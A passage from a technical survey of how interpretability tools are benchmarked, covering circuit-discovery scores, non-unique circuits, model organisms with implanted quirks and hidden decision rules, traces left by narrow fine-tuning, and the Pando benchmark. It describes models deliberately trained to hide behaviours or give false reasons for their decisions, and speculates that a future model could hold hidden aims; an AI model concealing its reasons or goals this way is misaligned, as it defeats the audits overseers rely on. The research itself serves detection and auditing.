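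Later entries improved on some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams submitted eight methods to this track. One team averaged the rankings produced by four methods, which raised the best CPR on IOI from 2.30 to 2.43 in GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen. Another team discarded connections whose effect was positive on some examples and negative on others. This gave very low CMD on IOI, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it gave 0.45, worse than the 0.14 EAP-IG had scored.

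The second track, causal variable localisation, tests a hypothesis about what a model represents and where. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model stores whether to carry a one. Consider "17 + 25" as the base and "30 + 47" as the source. The first sum carries a one and the second doesn't, so a program that receives the second sum's carry while adding the first pair outputs 32 instead of 42. If a set of features F in the language model stores the carry, replacing those features should also produce 32. Over a set D of such pairs, the score is the share on which the two outputs agree:

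accuracy = (1/|D|) Σ_(b,s) 1[P_{V←s}(b) = N_{F←s}(b)]

The term in square brackets counts 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a set of directions in the activations until the swaps produce the outputs the program predicts. Mueller and colleagues also tried selecting from existing features, such as individual numbers in the activations or patterns found by a sparse autoencoder. In one test, the methods had to find where Gemma represents the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Averaged over layers, DAS scored 77%, individual numbers 63%, and sparse-autoencoder patterns 51%. Across the benchmark, sparse-autoencoder patterns did no better than individual numbers, which they are meant to improve on.

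DAS learned from the program's correct answers, which an investigator wouldn't normally have. It may also find directions that the model doesn't normally use but that change the output when someone intervenes on them. Makelov and others raised this objection in 2023. Wu and others replied that the directions still let people predict and control the model. This is a good defence of using DAS for prediction and control, but not for learning what the model does without intervention.

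The carry variable exposed a difficulty with testing tools on models that have no implanted mechanism. Every method did poorly on it, with results at chance in Gemma and a best result of 65% in Llama. The tools may have failed, or the models may add numbers without storing a carry. With a Tracr model, the makers would know whether it stored one. Arad and colleagues report that one team improved results in this track with non-linear transformations of the activations, which could find variables that DAS misses. However, a flexible transformation trained on the program's answers might also do some of the calculation itself.

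| Approach | Exactness | Scale | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile a program (Tracr) | The makers know every weight's purpose | Short programs, far from a full language model | Low; mostly zeros, with separate space for each variable |
| Train to match a program (InterpBench) | The makers know which heads and MLP blocks matter on the task's inputs, but not how each works inside | Very small networks with one task each | Weights look natural, but the mechanism is imposed |
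| Intervene in an ordinary model (MIB) | The makers know only the effects of interventions | Up to 8 billion parameters | High, although the tasks are narrow |

### Whether there is one correct circuit

A benchmark that compares a tool's circuit with a reference circuit assumes that the reference is the only right answer. Very small networks already show how this can fail. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes one with three hidden units, whose output for an input x between 0 and 1 is

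v₁ − v₂ + v₃ = x − x + x = x

Removing any one of the three units gives a wrong answer, so a method that tests units one at a time keeps them all. But removing v₁ and v₂ together leaves v₃, which gives the right answer by itself. Neither the full set nor v₃ alone is obviously the better account of the behaviour, because the full set describes everything that is active and v₃ is the smallest part that gives the right answer.

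In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively counted the explanations that fit a tiny network. They trained the network, which had two hidden layers of three units, to calculate XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits that did this perfectly. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, meaning ways to label their units as logical operations such as AND and OR. They then started instead from two possible algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for matching places in the network. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

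As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to four operations. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, which might limit the number of interpretations, but they are also vastly larger. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

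Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that could perform IOI with all other connections set to zero. To find an alternative, they searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both solved the task every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined total, which is close to what chance would produce. The team then found 20 good sets, including one with just three connections. The search still found another good set after excluding any one of those three, so none of them was indispensable.

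Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms, each able to do the task on its own, and that benchmarks such as Tracr, InterpBench and MIB are wrongly built on the assumption that there is only one. But when they removed the first set of connections and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, although about 93% of the second set's connections were still in place. Either the 96 connections shared by the two sets matter a great deal, or the second set works only when the rest of the network is switched off. If the second explanation is right, the search may have found a subnetwork that can do the task but that the full model doesn't rely on. The criticism also applies less to InterpBench, where strict training penalises the influence of components outside the intended circuit.

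Other evidence also points to real redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that found several circuits writing the answer in parallel as the model reasoned step by step. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons, the individual units inside MLP blocks, in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A benchmark could therefore reduce the problem by using prompts that the model answers confidently. The same study found that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about which neurons mattered than giving them values from another input.

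A circuit may also be too general to explain a particular task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models. They scored the importance of each component on 1,000 examples per task, and defined the task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and once with individual neurons. To measure how specific a circuit was, they took the accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit and subtracted the average accuracy it lost when they removed the other tasks' circuits. The table gives their results with EAP-IG.

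| Unit of analysis | Median share of an example's components that are in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were stable across examples, but removing the addition circuit harmed a science task about as much as removing the science task's own circuit. Many of the shared components were MLP blocks that the model may need for almost everything. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task but changed from one example to the next. In a smaller test on one model, sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like neurons. A benchmark that scores a circuit only by the damage its removal causes would give credit for finding parts that every task needs. Removing a similarly sized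 circuit from another task is a useful control.

The choice of discovery method also made a large difference to which circuits were found. When Li and Subramani used a second method, its circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks overlapped with EAP-IG's circuits for the same task by only 0.23 on average. Overlap is the number of components the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

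The measured overlap between two models' mechanisms can depend on how the code breaks ties. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared a normal model with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero, using the ten attention heads with the most selected connections in each. Many heads had tied scores. Breaking ties by head number gave an overlap of 0.666, which would suggest a common mechanism, but breaking them at random gave 0.028. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected from a random baseline.

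They recommend that researchers report how they selected a circuit, how they broke ties, and what a random selection would have scored. Running the same tool twice isn't enough, because circuits can overlap almost as much by chance. Repeated extraction from one of their models gave overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80, while the random baseline for circuits of that size was 0.75 to 0.77.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether non-uniqueness matters. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Choosing between two circuits may be unnecessary if they predict a model's behaviour equally well on every input and under every intervention that anyone cares about. But explanations that agree on the test prompts may disagree elsewhere. For the two copies of the loan model, a wealthy applicant from QX7 would distinguish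 the postcode explanation from the income one. A benchmark should include such inputs, where rival mechanisms would produce different outputs.

Grading a tool by whether it finds a reference circuit is still reasonable when the benchmark's makers built the mechanism and checked that nothing else in the network affects the answer. In an ordinary model, it is safer to grade a circuit on its predictions. Sheng and Fu did something similar with proofs that combine two rules. In the model with 75% of its weights at zero, they removed the components that appeared in the circuit for the combined proof but not in the circuits for the separate rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. The size of the effect varied widely, but the circuits correctly predicted which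 ability would suffer, and this is true whether or not other circuits would have predicted it equally well.

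## Checking that the implant is a fair test

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways its makers didn't intend. Suppose the makers of the loan model train their copy only on applications from QX7. The copy may learn the rule, but its activations may also carry a faint signal about loans and postcodes whatever it reads, even a question about football. A tool that picks up this signal will do well on the benchmark but may miss the same rule in a model that learned it from years of ordinary lending records. The training might also damage the copy so badly that a good tool finds nothing. The makers need to rule out both problems before they score any tool.

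### Traces on unrelated text

*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) describes an early case of the first problem. Slocum had implanted false facts in models to test auditing methods, but the models brought up the facts in conversations only loosely related to them. Two colleagues applied the logit lens and could see the facts in the activations before anyone had asked a relevant question, which made the audit too easy.

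In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied the effect systematically. They ran each fine-tuned model and its base model on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, and averaged the difference between their activations:

δ_j = average of (h_j(fine-tuned) − h_j(base))

Here h_j is the list of activations at the j-th token in the model's middle layer. The comparison uses only the first five tokens of each text. Comparing a model's internals with those of a reference model in this way is called model diffing.

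They interpreted the differences in two ways. First, they used Patchscope, a method related to the logit lens, which inserts δ into a prompt that makes the model repeat words and records which word comes out. Second, they used δ as a steering vector while the model answered unrelated requests. When a model trained on risky financial advice was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, with steering it wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling your return.

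The team tested 33 model organisms built on seven models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played the Taboo game, and one had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. Depending on the group, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were related to the fine-tuning.

An investigator agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model's fine-tuning was about. A second language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. For a false-fact model, the investigator had to identify the general subject to get a 2, and specific facts to get a higher grade. The investigators without activation differences also received ordinary answers to 20 prompts.

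| What the investigator had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 further prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and up to 5 further prompts | 91% | 30% |

These would be excellent results for a tool if ordinary training left similar traces, but Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of broad chat training when they applied the method to chat-trained models. Training for a specialised field left weaker traces than those in the narrow model organisms. The narrow signal was also still detectable in a harder comparison, which used the model from before chat training as the reference.

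They suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them slightly better by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the base model's value:

h_new = P·h(base) + (I − P)·h(fine-tuned), where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

P keeps only the part of a list that points in the direction of δ, and I − P keeps everything else. If δ were (1, 0, 0), for example, the first number would come from the base model and the other two from the fine-tuned one. This replacement made all three models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, two of the three improved, as the overfitting explanation predicts. The third, a Gemma model, got slightly worse, but replacing other directions harmed it about as much.

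The proposed remedy is to mix in unrelated data. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 pieces of web text. Even the smallest addition reduced the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, no investigator averaged more than 2. But in one Llama model, the mixing also noticeably weakened the false facts, so it had removed part of the implant along with the trace. The researchers recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the implant.

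Narrow training is sometimes realistic. Cloud and Slocum point out that some companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data and deploy them. They also suggest that a future model with hidden aims might show signs of those aims in irrelevant contexts. Benchmark makers should still know whether their models show signs of their training in irrelevant contexts, because this determines which real models the scores might apply to.

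### One behaviour, seven recipes

A model that mentions submarines in every answer about war is easier to investigate than one that does so occasionally. Comparing training recipes is therefore informative only if the resulting models show the behaviour about equally often. Szablewski and colleagues note that AuditBench included several recipes but did not match behaviour rates, so differences between its models could be due to either the recipe or the behaviour rate.

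Their own collection has 61 model organisms built on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models, which have about a billion parameters each. It covers three quirks: eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines. The collection uses seven training recipes. Six of them use one of three methods (fine-tuning on example conversations, fine-tuning on synthetic documents, or DPO), either with quirk data alone or with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The seventh repeats the model's original DPO stage with altered data.

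The team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. On 435 held-out prompts, nearly all the models' rates were within six percentage points of the rate for the version with the altered original training. The rates still differed greatly between quirks. For the OLMo models, they were roughly 9 to 15% for Italian food and 75 to 81% for submarines. The unaltered OLMo already mentioned submarines in 21% of its answers to military prompts, so a behaviour rate is hard to interpret without the base model's rate.

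The team checked for the quirks on 1,000 unrelated prompts. The trained models in the main results showed their quirk 0.14% of the time on average, and never more than 1%. The team also gave a language model ordinary outputs, without telling it the quirk, and had it guess what the quirk was. Its guesses were fairly accurate for the OLMo submarine models trained on synthetic documents, so the team left those models out of the main comparison.

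The tools' results varied widely even when models had similar behaviour rates. The table shows the logit lens's results on the remaining OLMo submarine models. The last two columns give the highest probability, across three layers, that the logit lens assigned to submarine-related tokens. One column is for the lens applied to the difference between the model and its base model, and the other is for the lens applied to the model alone.

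| Training recipe | Behaviour rate | Difference from base | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO within the original training | 80.5% | 3.4% | 0.08% |
| DPO afterwards, mixed data | 77.5% | 9.5% | 0.05% |
| DPO afterwards, quirk data only | 74.9% | 20.8% | 0.05% |
| Example conversations, mixed data | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.02% |
| Example conversations, quirk data only | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.02% |

If the logit lens had access to the base model, it would look twenty times as good on a benchmark built with the last recipe as on one built with the first. Without the base model, the order roughly reverses, but the values are so small and noisy that a user would probably notice nothing in any of the five.

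Activation oracles, steering and the Jacobian lens varied in similar ways. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for the different formats in which layers store information. No recipe was consistently the easiest across quirks, tools and base models. The most regular pattern was that models made by altering the original training were among the hardest for activation oracles and steering. Szablewski and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders on 12 of the Gemma models. On unrelated prompts, only one model gave a result above the noise level, which they estimated by searching for one quirk in models that had a different one.

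Distillation made an even larger difference. The team distilled the trained models, and some prompted ones, into 96 students. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the trained models but 16.3% on students of trained teachers. The success rate was lowest for students of DPO teachers, at 5.6%, compared with 28.9% for students whose teachers had learned from example conversations.

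This may be because a student never sees the odd style of the original fine-tuning data. It learns from the teacher's normal writing, where the quirk is only one part. If so, much of the success on the trained models came from detecting the odd style. Distilled models are a convenient source of hard test cases, but a low score on them doesn't prove that they are more realistic or that a natural fault would be equally hard to find.

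Szablewski and colleagues' results on mixing conflict with those of Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons of OLMo models, adding an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered the activation oracle's accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two, and left it about the same in four. Several differences between the studies might explain the conflict. Minder and colleagues kept the number of quirk documents fixed, so a weaker implant could account for some of the drop they found, at least in the Llama model. Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour rate roughly fixed, which sometimes took more quirk data. For example, they trained the mixed DPO version of the cake model on about 6,750 quirk examples and the unmixed version on about 2,700. They also used far fewer training examples than the 40,000 documents in the other study, so there may have been less overfitting for mixing to remove.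 Much of their unrelated data came from a source that was about 36% duplicates, which may have made the data less effective. Mixing is worth trying, but benchmark makers have to measure whether it worked.

The source of the training data also mattered. When the team retrained the submarine models on freshly generated examples, the quirk was generally harder to find, even though the models showed it at a similar rate. Changing the base model sometimes changed which recipe was hardest. Shuffling the training data made little difference, which suggests that the gaps between recipes are not random variation between training runs, but the team tested this only on the cake models, where the tools found little to begin with. All three quirks are harmless and both base models are small, so the size of these effects in larger models is unknown.

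### Measuring the damage

A matched behaviour rate doesn't guarantee that a model still works normally in other respects. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, reports tests of several published collections, including AuditBench. Most of the models kept their general knowledge but became worse at following instructions and less consistent in their preferences between outcomes. One AuditBench model, based on Qwen, used its reasoning format correctly every time before fine-tuning but only 56% of the time afterwards.

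Some models also leaked their training data. The synthetic documents behind AuditBench describe an invented AI system and the laboratory that built it. Among 18,584 texts from the Qwen models trained on such documents, 15.2% mentioned the system or the laboratory by name. The team examined 300 of these leaks and judged 41% to be unrelated to the prompt. About half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as an established fact.

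Commenters on the note disputed how serious the damage was. One of AuditBench's makers said the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning and that its main results came from Llama models. Another commenter argued that a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less well, which seems a fair objection to treating every lost point as damage. The objection doesn't address leaks, though, and the same commenter agreed that overly conspicuous quirks are a problem for audits. A third group reported a method that generates many texts and picks out those to which the model organism assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. An auditor who read these texts identified the hidden behaviour in 73% of AuditBench cases on average, without any explanation of the model's internals.

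Wang and colleagues propose five measures that a model's makers should report. The last four are scaled so that 1 means no detectable difference from the base model. All eleven earlier projects they reviewed had measured the behaviour rate, but only four had fully reported general knowledge and none had fully reported chat quality.

| Measure | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rate | Prompts with and without the trigger | The two rates, r and r_c |
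| General knowledge | MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | Accuracy ÷ base model's accuracy, at most 1 |
| Chat quality | MT-Bench, which has a language model grade open-ended answers | Grade ÷ base model's grade, at most 1 |
| Naturalness of reasoning | A judge guesses which model wrote a solution to a maths problem | 2(1 − d), at most 1, where d is the judge's accuracy |
| Naturalness of activations | The first five tokens of unrelated text, as in the Minder study | 1 − the share of decoded tokens related to the implant |

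If the judge in the fourth test is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, the model scores 2(1 − 0.5) = 1. If the judge is right 77% of the time, the score is 0.46.

The published Pando models use a hidden rule to make decisions, such as whether to recommend buying a car with given features. Wang and colleagues tested 80 of these models that had learned to answer only yes or no. On average, they scored 0.857 for chat quality and 0.467 for naturalness of reasoning. When asked to explain a decision, one model gave no reason. An investigator might think the model was concealing its reason, when the training had only made it worse at conversation.

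The team retrained all 80 models with DPO on the same rules, again requiring them to apply the rules with at least 95% accuracy. The average scores rose to about 0.94 and 0.88. The rules had been implanted just as well before the retraining, so measuring the behaviour rate alone would not have revealed the damage.

### Whether the damage changes a tool's score

Wang and colleagues had two versions of each Pando model, so they could compare tools on the same rule. An investigator saw ten decisions and a tool's output and wrote down a rule, which a second language model used to predict 90 other decisions. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Changes in the four scores accounted for 25% of the variation in its improvement, beyond what the decision tree's complexity explained. For most of the other tools, improvement was not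 reliably linked to changes in the scores.

In one pair, the rule depended on a car's brand, price and number of seats. On six BMWs that got a "no", the token "BMW" had an average rank of 22.6 among the logit lens's top tokens in the original model and 7.9 in the retrained one. With the original model, the investigator's rule included only the price in four of five runs. With the retrained model, it included brand and price in four of five, and the average accuracy of the investigator's predictions rose from 0.56 to 0.76.

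Comparing different rules would have been misleading. Nearly every tool did better on the original models with better general abilities, but so did an investigator that saw only the ten decisions and never interacted with the model, so the model's abilities couldn't have helped it. Simple rules are probably both easier to guess and less damaging to the model when training implants them. Once the researchers accounted for the rules' complexity, the link disappeared. Benchmark makers who compare tools across several properties need a similar check.

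The researchers also reanalysed 19 of the OLMo models from the Szablewski collection. Among models with the same quirk, the logit lens, when applied to the model alone, worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge. The rank correlation was +0.76, where +1 means two orderings match exactly and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was +0.61 for chat quality and +0.58 for naturalness of reasoning.

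Most of the correlation reflects a difference between training recipes, so it doesn't establish that healthier models are easier to interpret. The DPO models had better knowledge scores and higher logit-lens scores than the rest, but something about DPO other than its effect on knowledge could have raised the logit-lens scores. The correlation did not appear with activation oracles, or with the logit lens when it had the base model for comparison. The logit-lens probabilities were also tiny, as the last column of the submarine table shows.

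The medical models gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues trained 603 candidates with the gender, age and race biases described earlier, and kept the 163 that showed their bias reliably enough. They measured what share of the tokens from the Jacobian lens related to the bias. For race, this share was higher in models with better medical accuracy (+0.49) and better chat quality (+0.29). For gender and age, it was lower in models with better chat quality (−0.40 and −0.49). Damage to a model can therefore make a property easier or harder to find, so the makers can't correct a tool's score by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

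The biases also differed in how often they showed in the models' reasoning. When they gave a biased answer, the race models cited the patient's race 79% of the time on average, the gender models cited gender 44% of the time, and the age models cited age only 9% of the time. The more often a model cited the relevant trait, the better an investigator did by questioning alone (+0.79). All three white-box tools helped with race, but steering made results worse for age. In one attempt on an age-bias model, steering caused a reply to mention lithium, a drug that was not in the question. The investigator spent the rest of that attempt pursuing a supposed preference for lithium and never tested the patient's age.

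### Blending the model back towards its base

The blending described earlier can reverse some of the damage. Each blended weight is q times the trained model's weight plus 1 − q times the base model's. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.60 in the trained one, q = 0.8 gives 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.58, which keeps four fifths of the change from training. The model may not keep four fifths of the behaviour, because behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights.

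In the age-bias example, Wang and colleagues required the model to recommend aggressive treatment for at least 60% of questions about young patients and at most 30% of matched questions about other patients. The base model already recommended it for about 30% and 23% of these questions, respectively.

| Version | Biased answers for young patients | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, q = 1 | 72% | Yes |
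| Blended, q from 0.9 down to 0.8 | 74–76% | Yes |
| Blended, q = 0.6 or lower | Below 60% | No |

The small rise from 72% is one or two answers on a 50-question test. As q fell across the whole range, medical accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.97 of the base model's, and naturalness of reasoning rose from 0.91 to 1. The makers should therefore choose the lowest q that meets the requirement and test it on questions they didn't use to choose it.

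The average benefit was smaller than in this example. Among the age-bias models that met the requirement, blending raised the combined score from 0.958 to 0.970. For race and gender, where the DPO models were already close to the base model, it added 0.005 or less. Only 13 of the 135 blended age-bias versions met the requirement.

The researchers also recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, but their DPO models needed an extra loss term that directly rewarded the preferred answer. Without that term, 43% of the age models' replies and 70% of the race models' replies contained no usable answer. The researchers advise against adding chat data by default because it made the reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons, and the medical models' activations showed almost no trace of the implant even without it. This advice fits with the earlier evidence on mixing if makers add chat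 data only to remove a trace they have found. Even then, mixing may not remove the trace. In the OLMo cake models trained on synthetic documents, about 23% of the decoded tokens related to the implant without mixing and 25% with it.

### Checks before scoring

The checks below combine these studies' recommendations and apply them to the loan model. Wang and colleagues caution that their measures are only proxies for realism, and that they found only correlations between these measures and tools' results. Both they and Arcadia Alignment warn about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less informative once people optimise for it. A copy of the loan model could match the original on every test here and still hold the QX7 rule in a form that no ordinary training would produce.

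| Check | Test on the loan model | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour with the trigger | New applications from QX7 | Too few rejections, or different rates in copies that the makers want to compare |
| Behaviour without the trigger | The same applications with other postcodes, given to the copy and the original | The copy rejects many more than the original |
| Leakage | Unrelated requests, read by someone who doesn't know the rule | Mentions of QX7, or names and phrases from the training data |
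| Retained ability | General knowledge, conversation, and ordinary lending decisions | A clear drop from the original |
| Natural text | A judge compares reasoning from the copy and the original on unrelated problems | The judge can tell them apart much more than half the time |
| Natural activations | Differences from the original on the first tokens of unrelated text | Tokens about loans, postcodes or rejection |
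| Several recipes | Copies made with DPO, example conversations, synthetic documents and distillation, at matched behaviour rates | A tool succeeds with only one recipe |
| Several base models | The same rule implanted in models from different families | The ranking of tools changes |

The first six checks apply to a single copy, and the makers can repair or discard a copy that fails. The last two need tool results, so the makers have to train the extra copies beforehand and report scores separately for each recipe and base model. If a tool finds the rule in 90% of attempts on copies trained with example conversations but only 10% of attempts on distilled copies, an average of 50% would be far from the actual rate for either kind.

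## Setting the baseline by questioning the model

Once a copy of the loan model has passed these checks, its makers can give it to investigators. To measure what a tool contributes, the makers also need to know how often investigators would find the QX7 rule just by talking to the model and reading its decisions.

### The elicitation confounder

Suppose an investigator runs a sparse autoencoder on the loan model and sees several active features about places. She asks the model whether it treats any area differently, and it names QX7. The model might have given the same reply to anyone who asked about areas, in which case it would be a mistake to credit the autoencoder. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark designed to avoid this mistake, calls it the elicitation confounder.

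A language model's output can include a statement of the hidden rule. The image benchmark didn't have this problem, because a ResNet-50 outputs only class labels, which can't describe a rule such as labeling forks as cicadas.

That statement may also be false, so a baseline that relies on models' descriptions of themselves will be strong only when those descriptions are truthful. In Pando, Zhong and colleagues used training to control how truthful each model's explanations were, then compared the tools separately for each kind of model.

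Tools that answer in words, such as activation oracles, need a further control. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) proposes giving the tool's language model only the text the examined model read, with no activations. If it answers the test questions just as well, the test isn't measuring what the tool gets from the activations.

### 720 models with hidden decision trees

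Each Pando model makes a yes-or-no decision from ten named fields. In one scenario it decides whether to buy a car. Brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition have two possible values each, while year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price are numbers. The other two scenarios are choosing a film and judging whether a request to an AI system violates policy.

The hidden rule is a randomly drawn decision tree, which is a flow chart that tests one field at a time. With a tree of depth 1, the rule might be to buy any car from 2010 or earlier. A tree of depth 3 has eight paths, each ending in a yes-or-no answer. Every path tests the same three fields, but the order and the thresholds can differ between branches. Zhong and colleagues used depths from 1 to 4 and kept the share of "yes" answers between 40% and 60%.

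The team fine-tuned copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 100,000 examples each. The examples used about 1,000 different wordings, and the test used a wording not found in any of them. The team kept only models that applied their rule correctly in more than 95% of held-out cases. There were 20 models for each combination of scenario, depth and type of explanation, for a total of 720.

Some models learned to follow each decision with a truthful reason, such as low oversight, disabled logging and a risk estimate above 70. Others learned to give a false reason drawn from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one, such as an unauthorised user with a low trust score. The rest learned to answer only "yes" or "no". The researchers questioned a model by prefilling its response with its decision and the word "because", then letting it continue for ten tokens.

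Every method received the same ten randomly chosen cases with the model's decisions. GPT-5.1 read these, together with the output of at most one tool, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 other cases, and the score was the share of the model's decisions that it predicted correctly. The baseline used only the ten cases.

### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can improve predictions:

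0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

X is a new case, and Y is the model's decision on it. D is the record of earlier cases and decisions, V is the explanation the model gave, and W is the tool's output. Acc*(D, V) is the accuracy of the best possible predictor of Y that uses D, V and X, and Acc*(D, V, W) is the accuracy of the best one that also uses W. The last term, I(Y; W | D, V, X), is the conditional mutual information, calculated with natural logarithms. It measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X.

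The difference can't be negative, because a predictor can always ignore the tool. The upper limit follows because a tool improves the best guess only by changing the probability of a "yes". The gain in accuracy is at most the average size of that change, which Pinsker's inequality limits in terms of the amount of information.

Suppose, for example, that everything an investigator knows about the loan model gives the next applicant a 70% chance of approval. Predicting approval is then right 70% of the time. A tool's output raises the chance to 100% in half of such cases and lowers it to 40% in the other half. The investigator now predicts approval in the first half, which is always right, and rejection in the second, which is right 60% of the time. Overall accuracy is 80%, a gain of 10 percentage points. The mutual information is about 0.27, so the formula gives an upper bound of 37 points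 on the gain. If the output had moved the chance to 90% or 50% instead, it would still have carried information but would not have improved accuracy, because approval would have remained at least as likely as rejection in every case.

When a model states its whole rule truthfully, D, V and X already determine Y, so the mutual information is zero and no tool can help a perfect investigator. Real investigators such as GPT-5.1 are imperfect, but a tool might still help them by presenting information they already had in a form that is easier to use. Because the formula doesn't rule this out, it can't replace an experiment with the investigators who will use the tool.

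### How much ten examples can settle

The following count is a simplification and does not come from the Pando paper. It assumes that each of the ten fields has two possible values and that every rule answers "yes" to exactly half of all possible cases. A depth-1 rule depends on one field, and either value of that field can mean "yes", so there are 20 such rules. Identifying one of them takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

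For depth 3, there are 120 ways to choose three fields out of ten. Three fields have eight combinations of values, and there are 70 ways to answer "yes" to four of the eight. Twelve of these ignore at least one field, which leaves 58. That makes 120 × 58 = 6,960 rules, or about 13 bits.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 rules. This is more than enough at depth 1. At depth 3, on average at least about seven rules will fit the ten answers equally well, and the investigator cannot determine by reasoning alone which of them the model uses.

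The table compares this count with Pando's results for models that learned only to answer "yes" or "no". RelP (relevance patching) is a white-box tool based on gradients. The tree-voting program, which has no access to the model's internals, draws 200,000 random trees, discards those that contradict the ten decisions, and predicts each new case by a vote among the rest.

| Depth | Possible rules in the simplified count | Bits needed | Ten examples only | Tree voting | RelP |
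|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.3 | 94.4% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 90 | 6.5 | 83.9% | 86.6% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 6,960 | 12.8 | 64.5% | 66.2% | 70.9% |
| 4 | about 2.6 million | 21.3 | 57.2% | 58.2% | 60.8% |

At depth 2, accuracy is already lower than the count would suggest. Half of Pando's fields are numbers, so an investigator has to find thresholds as well as fields, and there are many more possible rules. At depth 3, GPT-5.1 did almost as well from the examples as a program that knew in advance that the rule was a tree. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from having too few examples rather than from poor reasoning about them. A white-box tool could help by providing information that the examples don't.

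### Gradients help, and the other tools mostly don't

The gradient methods use the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no":

Δ(x) = score of "yes" − score of "no"

importance of field F = Σ_(t in F) ‖∂Δ/∂e_t‖

Here e_t is the embedding of token t, and the sum is over the tokens in the field. A field scores highly if small changes to its tokens would strongly affect the decision. RelP works similarly but changes how the calculation passes back through the layers.

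The table shows average accuracy over all scenarios and depths. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±2 points for every method except nearest neighbour, which copies the decision from the most similar of the ten cases and has narrower intervals.

| Method | No explanation | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Prefilling | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
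| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Similarity of activations to tokens | 74.6% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Tree voting | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
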